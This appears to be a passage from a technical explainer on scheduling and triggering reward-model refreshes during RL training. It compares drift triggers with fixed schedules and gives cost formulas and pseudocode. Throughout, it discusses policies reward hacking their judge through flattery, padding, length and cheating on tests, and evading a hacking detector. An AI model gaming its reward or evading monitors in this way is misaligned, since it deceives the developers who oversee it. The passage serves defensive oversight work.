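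The method for choosing the new pairs may have contributed. Every preferred answer had to score in the top quarter under the old reward model, so the labels could have passed on that model's undiscovered errors. The new model's accuracy on a fixed test set was 78.6%, compared with 78.5% for the old one, so that test did not reveal the problem either.

Baldo and colleagues conclude that inspection must continue after the judge is retrained, and Dynalize improved results again with the new reward model. But an inspector, like a trigger, misses exploits it doesn't recognise, so an inspection that finds nothing doesn't prove the judge is sound. The developer still needs human labels on a random sample of recent answers.

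## Fixed schedules and triggers compared

A drift trigger is worth using only if it gives better results than a fixed schedule after accounting for the checks it needs. No published experiment seems to have compared the two while a policy was training against the judge. The closest evidence comes from a judge that graded a stream of customer chats and from ordinary prediction models that companies retrain as their data change.

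### A schedule and a trigger on the same judge

Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026), in *PromptOps*, compared fixed schedules and triggers on a prompted judge, GPT-5.4-nano, which scored conversations between shoppers and chatbots from 1 to 5. People had rated the conversations for bias, toxicity and personalisation, and the average of three ratings counted as the correct score. Each test stream had 500 items, and the mix of human scores changed abruptly after item 214. The researchers measured the judge's mean absolute error, the average distance between its score and the correct one.

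A refresh rewrote the judge's prompt in one of two ways. In rubric synthesis, a stronger model wrote twelve candidate rubrics, six from scratch and six by revising the current one. The program tested them against the current prompt on a small sample and kept the best. In GEPA, a published optimisation method, a language model reviews the judge's mistakes and proposes new prompts, and the program keeps several prompts that each do well on different examples.

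The schedule refreshed the judge at items 20, 50, 95, 163, 265 and 417, with each gap about 50% longer than the one before. The trigger fired when the mean error over a window of the latest 20 or 50 items reached a threshold of 0.4 or 0.6. The program then emptied the window, so the trigger could not fire again until another 20 or 50 items had arrived. The table shows the median error over three streams.

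| Refresh rule in the study by Kleinkop and colleagues | Rubric synthesis | GEPA |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Trigger, 20 items, threshold 0.4 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| Trigger, 20 items, threshold 0.6 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Trigger, 50 items, threshold 0.4 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| Trigger, 50 items, threshold 0.6 | 0.56 | 0.54 |

Seven of the eight triggered settings matched or beat the schedule. The figure for scheduled GEPA is 0.59 in this comparison but 0.55 elsewhere in the study, for what appears to be the same setting. Using 0.55 reduces the best GEPA trigger's lead from 0.10 to 0.06, but all four GEPA triggers still beat the schedule.

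The best setting also refreshed the judge most often. The study gives no counts, but a 20-item window allows up to 25 refreshes in 500 items, compared with six on the schedule. The judge's error averaged 0.47 under this setting, above the 0.4 threshold, so the trigger probably fired repeatedly whether or not anything had changed. A fixed schedule of one refresh every 20 items might have done as well, but the researchers didn't test one. The trigger that fired least often did better than the schedule with GEPA but worse with rubric synthesis.

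The fixed schedule also performed worse because of when the shift came, which was 51 items before the next refresh and after the gaps between refreshes had grown long. Just before the shift, the scheduled rubric judge had 58% less error than a judge whose prompt never changed, but over the next 51 items it had 12% more. A shift near the start of the stream, where refreshes were only 30 to 70 items apart, would have done less damage.

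The choice of test examples may have mattered as much as the timing. By default, each refresh learned from the items since the previous refresh and tested candidate prompts on the items the previous refresh had learned from. At item 265, those test items were numbers 96 to 163, all from before the shift, so the program chose a prompt for the new conversations by how well each candidate scored the old ones. In another type of stream, the rubric judge's error rose from 1.10 to 1.33 after this refresh and fell to 0.44 only after the refresh at item 417, whose test items included some from after the shift. Kleinkop and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but if it is right, some of the trigger's advantage came from reaching newer test items sooner.

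The experiment also gave the trigger unusually good information. Every human rating was available immediately and treated as correct, whereas real ratings arrive late and raters disagree. The conversations already existed, so the judge could not affect them. During training, the judge's scores would have pushed the policy toward answers that the new prompt overrated.

### What ordinary models add

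Researchers have compared schedules and triggers more thoroughly for models that predict things like electricity prices. In *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models*, Mahadevan and Mathioudakis (2023) measure the resources used in retraining and the harm from an outdated model in the same unit. For example, if retraining takes 5 seconds and the developer considers that as bad as 150 wrong predictions, each second counts as 30 wrong predictions.

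CARA has three versions. The threshold version retrains when the estimated harm from the old model passes a limit. The cumulative version adds up the harm since the last retraining and retrains when the total passes a limit. The periodic version retrains at a fixed interval. The researchers tuned each version on 25 batches of past data and then ran it on later batches. They also tested two standard drift detectors, which don't account for the cost of retraining. ADWIN fires when recent data differ enough from older data, and DDM fires when the error rate rises. The table shows how much each rule's total cost exceeded that of the best schedule chosen in hindsight, averaged over a range of retraining costs.

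| Data | Threshold | Cumulative | Periodic | Never retrain | ADWIN | DDM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity prices | 8% | 40% | 64% | 17% | 286% | 157% |
| Flight delays | 6% | 5% | 5% | 141% | 86% | 100% |
| Forest types | 26% | 28% | 38% | 189% | 74% | 57% |

The tuned schedule beat both drift detectors on all three datasets, so responding to data does not by itself make a trigger better. The detectors triggered retraining equally often whether it was cheap or expensive. The tuned threshold did best overall, but it had no advantage on flight delays, and the schedule slightly beat it on an artificial dataset in which the correct labels reversed every ten batches. On electricity prices, never retraining cost less than retraining on a schedule.

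The cost measure favours the threshold version because it includes the estimate of harm that this version monitors. On electricity prices, the threshold version was the least accurate of the three. It was right 68% of the time after an average of 2.4 retrainings, compared with 70% after 7.8 for the periodic version and 72% after 20 for ADWIN.

In *When to retrain a machine learning model*, Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025) measured harm directly by the error rate. They added up the error rates in each period, plus a fixed penalty for every retraining. A retraining that cuts the error rate by 10 percentage points takes nine periods to offset a penalty of 0.9, and one period to offset a penalty of 0.1.

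The paper's method, UPF, forecasts how accurate the current model and possible new ones would be in future periods. It retrains if that lowers a cautious, 95th-percentile estimate of the total cost. Averaged over a range of charges, UPF had the lowest cost on six of seven datasets. The next table shows its results on electricity prices, with the number of retrainings averaged over several trials.

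| Rule | Retrainings, charge 0.9 | Total cost | Retrainings, charge 0.1 | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UPF | 0.1 | 2.69 | 2.5 | 2.24 |
| CARA, threshold | 0 | 2.78 | 0.3 | 2.73 |
| CARA, periodic | 1.0 | 3.34 | 1.0 | 2.54 |
| ADWIN | 1.0 | 3.27 | 1.0 | 2.47 |
| Best in hindsight | 0 | 2.68 | 5.6 | 1.93 |

When retraining took a lot of resources, CARA's threshold version beat its periodic version, mostly because it never retrained. When retraining took few resources, the periodic version did better, because the threshold version still hardly ever retrained. The better choice between a schedule and a trigger can therefore depend on the resources a refresh takes, even with the same data and model.

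Regol and colleagues also prove a limit on the number of retrainings, which can show that retraining isn't worthwhile before a developer builds anything. Over T periods, the best plan includes at most T − √(c/L) retrainings, where c is the charge and L is the most that one more period of training data can change a model's error rate. With T = 10, c = 0.9 and L = 0.01, the limit is about 0.5, so the best plan is never to retrain.

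Valli V and Ji (2026), in *Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining*, compared a triggered rule with a schedule that makes about as many updates, which the chat study did not do. Their system learns when to update a model that predicts flight delays. For each window of 200 flights, it uses current drift and accuracy to estimate whether updating or waiting will bring more benefit. They scored the predictions with F1, which combines the share of predicted delays that were real with the share of real delays that the model predicted. A perfect model scores 1.

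The learned rule updated the model in 1.6% of windows and reached an F1 of 0.207. A fixed schedule updated it in 9.9% of windows and reached 0.172. A plain trigger, which fired when drift stayed above a threshold for three windows in a row, updated it in 11.5% and reached 0.155. The trigger's results varied widely between runs, however. The learned rule also beat a fixed schedule that updated about as rarely, which suggests that its timing helped.

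These scores are too low to support strong conclusions. About 17.5% of the flights were late, so a model that predicted a delay for every flight would have an F1 of roughly 0.30, well above any of these scores. The comparison of running times also leaves out monitoring. Two findings are still useful warnings for anyone designing a trigger. A threshold tuned on the flight data didn't work reliably on electricity data. And when Valli V and Ji rewarded the learned rule for improving accuracy instead of F1, the number of updates rose from about 8 to 169 and the F1 fell.

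In all three studies, the rules that did well were learned from past data or from the results of earlier updates. Such learning helps only if future drift resembles past drift.

### Drift caused by the judge

A policy changes in response to the judge's scores, so each refresh also changes the drift that follows it. This differs from predicting flight delays, where the model's errors don't cause the delays. If a new judge stops rewarding padding, the policy may start producing flattery instead, and a trigger threshold tuned while the policy was padding its answers may be useless.

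Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, give a model that covers both kinds of drift. In each round, a share q of the data reflects outside changes, and the rest reflects how the world has responded to the model now in use. They compare the retrained model with the round's stable model, the one that retraining would leave unchanged. Under their assumptions, each retraining multiplies the distance between the two by at most

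(1 − q)k,

where k is larger when the data respond more strongly to a change in the model.

Suppose k is 2. If 90% of the data reflect outside changes, the factor is 0.2, and retraining removes at least four-fifths of the distance. If only 10% do, the factor is 1.8, and retraining might still work but is no longer guaranteed to. Ordinary prediction models are usually closer to the 90% case. A policy training on a fixed set of prompts is close to q = 0, since nearly all the drift is a response to the judge. If the developer changes the mix of prompts halfway through a run, the resulting drift comes from outside, and the evidence from ordinary models applies better.

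Better timing alone may not be enough. *The Limitations of Model Retraining in the Face of Performativity* (2024) proves that simply retraining on recent data can settle on a worse model than necessary, even when the model affects the data in a simple way. Adding regularisation, a penalty that restrains the fitted model, corrected this in the cases the paper studied.

Developers can stop drift caused by training, because the policy doesn't change while training is paused. This is an advantage over drift in something like electricity prices, which keep changing while a company gathers new data.

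### How much a trigger can save

The interval formula from the fixed-schedule analysis gives a rough value for a trigger. With C as the expense of a refresh and a as the rate at which harm grows, the average cost per step at the best interval is √(2Ca). If a varies during a run, a single fixed interval can do no better than

√(2C × average of a).

A perfect trigger would use the best interval in each phase, so its cost would be the average of √(2Ca) over the run. This is never higher than the cost of the fixed interval, and the two are equal when a is constant. Even a perfect trigger therefore has no advantage over the fixed interval if the judge always decays at the same rate.

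Suppose C = 200, a is 0.01 for half the run and 0.04 for the other half, and each phase lasts much longer than the refresh intervals within it. The average a is 0.025, so the best fixed interval is about 126 steps, at a cost of √10, or about 3.16, per step. A perfect trigger would refresh every 200 steps in the slow phases, at a cost of 2 per step, and every 100 steps in the fast phases, at a cost of 4. Its average cost would be 3.00 per step, only about 5% less than with the fixed schedule.

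The saving is much larger if the harm comes in bursts. Suppose a is zero for 90% of the run and 0.1 for the other 10%. The average of a is then 0.01, and the best fixed schedule refreshes every 200 steps at a cost of 2.00. A perfect trigger would never refresh in the quiet phases and would refresh about every 63 steps in the bursts, at a cost of 6.32. Its average cost over the whole run would be 0.63, which is 68% less than the fixed schedule's.

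The developer has to subtract the cost of monitoring from these savings. If the 200 for a refresh pays for 2,000 human labels, each label costs 0.1, so checking 100 new labels every 100 steps costs 0.10 per step. With the 100-label rule described earlier, a sound judge would trigger a false alarm about once in 8,900 labels, and the wasted refreshes add about 0.02 per step. Together, these costs reduce the saving from 0.16 to 0.04 in the run with two moderate rates and from 1.37 to about 1.25 in the run with bursts.

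Detection delay can eliminate the trigger's remaining advantage. The next table shows the cost in the run with bursts when the trigger fires different numbers of steps after each refresh within a burst. These figures exclude monitoring and false alarms.

| Rule | Cost per step |
|---|---|
| Fixed schedule, every 200 steps | 2.00 |
| Trigger fires after 63 steps | 0.63 |
| Trigger fires after 200 steps | 1.10 |
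| Trigger fires after 400 steps | 2.05 |
| Trigger fires after 1,000 steps | 5.02 |

A trigger that takes 400 steps to fire is slightly worse than the schedule. The two-day wait for human labels in the earlier example makes the delay at least 1,000 steps. A developer with that delay should use the fixed schedule or pause training while people label the answers.

It isn't clear how closely real policy training resembles the run with bursts. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained policies against frozen reward models on three tasks, and harm began at different times. When policies exploited the reward model through flattery, true performance kept pace with the reward for a long time before the two diverged. When they exploited length, performance peaked early and then declined. When they cheated on programming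 tests, performance collapsed early and abruptly. A trigger is more useful for long quiet periods and sudden collapses than for a steady decline, when the timing of updates has little need to adapt.

### A combined rule

A developer who doesn't know which pattern to expect can combine a schedule with a trigger. Beigi and colleagues did something similar with a detector of reward hacking, which they trained against a policy that was learning to evade it. They updated the detector at fixed intervals during a warm-up period, and afterward only when its average confidence that the policy's recent answers were genuine rose above a threshold, a sign that it was missing reward hacking. They don't report results for a schedule alone.

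For a judge, the combined rule could look like this:

```
age = 0
alarm = false

repeat until the run ends:
    train the policy for one step
    age = age + 1

    if age is a multiple of CHECK_INTERVAL:
        sample answers from the current policy
        measure the monitored quantity
        if it crosses the threshold:
            alarm = true

    if age >= MAX_AGE or (alarm and age >= MIN_GAP):
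        if there are too few fresh labels:
            pause policy training until they arrive
        train a new judge
        test it on labels kept out of its training
        if it fails:
            stop the run and have people investigate
        replace the old judge
        measure a new baseline for the trigger
        age = 0
        alarm = false
```

As with scheduled refreshes, the policy's behaviour can't delay regular checks, and the developer can plan the labelling in advance. The checks could measure agreement with human labels, the gap between two judges or the spread of a known exploit. They should include some human labels on randomly chosen answers, because the other measures can miss errors that several models share.

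**The trigger.** The trigger handles bursts of harm between scheduled refreshes. The developer measures its baseline again for each new judge.

Without a minimum gap between refreshes, a noisy trigger could replace the judge before the policy has adjusted to it. The gap should be long enough for PPO's value function to settle and to gather labels for the next refresh. Theory also supports waiting when the data respond strongly to the model. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) finds that collecting more samples before each release can reach the same accuracy with far fewer releases than updating the model after every sample. If the number of samples per release grows with the square of the number of releases so far, cutting the error to a hundredth takes about 10 releases instead of 100, but about 1,000 samples instead of 100, ignoring constants. *Performative Prediction*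 (2023) concludes that the better choice depends on the relative costs of samples and releases. In the run with bursts, a minimum gap of 100 steps raises the cost of a perfect trigger only from 0.63 to 0.70.

A drift trigger can fail to fire because it has stopped working. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) describes a run with no visible reward hacking in which the policy's internal representations still drifted, so the monitor would probably have misclassified any later hacks. A maximum age for the judge, after which it is refreshed even if the trigger hasn't fired, limits how long such a failure can last. With a maximum age of 400 steps, refreshes in quiet phases add 0.45 to the cost per step in the run with bursts. If the trigger never fires, the judge is refreshed every 400 steps, at a cost of 2.50. This is worse than the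 best fixed schedule but half the cost of a trigger that fires after 1,000 steps.

If the alarm goes off and there are no fresh labels, pausing training lets the developer avoid both training against a suspect judge and risking co-drift by refreshing the judge with its own labels. In a burst, 1,000 more steps against the old judge would do 50,000 units of harm, equal to the cost of 250 refreshes. If idle computers are expensive, the developer might label a second small sample to confirm the alarm before pausing. Refreshes at the maximum age should rarely require a pause, because the developer knows the latest possible date and can order the labels in advance. Before training resumes, people should compare the policy's answers with those of an earlier saved version.

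With these settings, and a trigger that fires as soon as the minimum gap allows, the combined rule has a cost of about 1.27 per step in the run with bursts, including monitoring and false alarms, compared with 2.00 for the best fixed schedule. But if a is constant at 0.01, the cost of the same fixed schedule is still 2.00, and adding the trigger can only increase it.

A developer could therefore start with the schedule alone and record when the trigger would have caused a refresh. If agreement decays at about the same rate over several intervals, there is no reason to switch the trigger on. If the checks show long stable periods broken by sudden falls in agreement, there is a reason to switch it on, and the records will help the developer choose a threshold for that judge and task.
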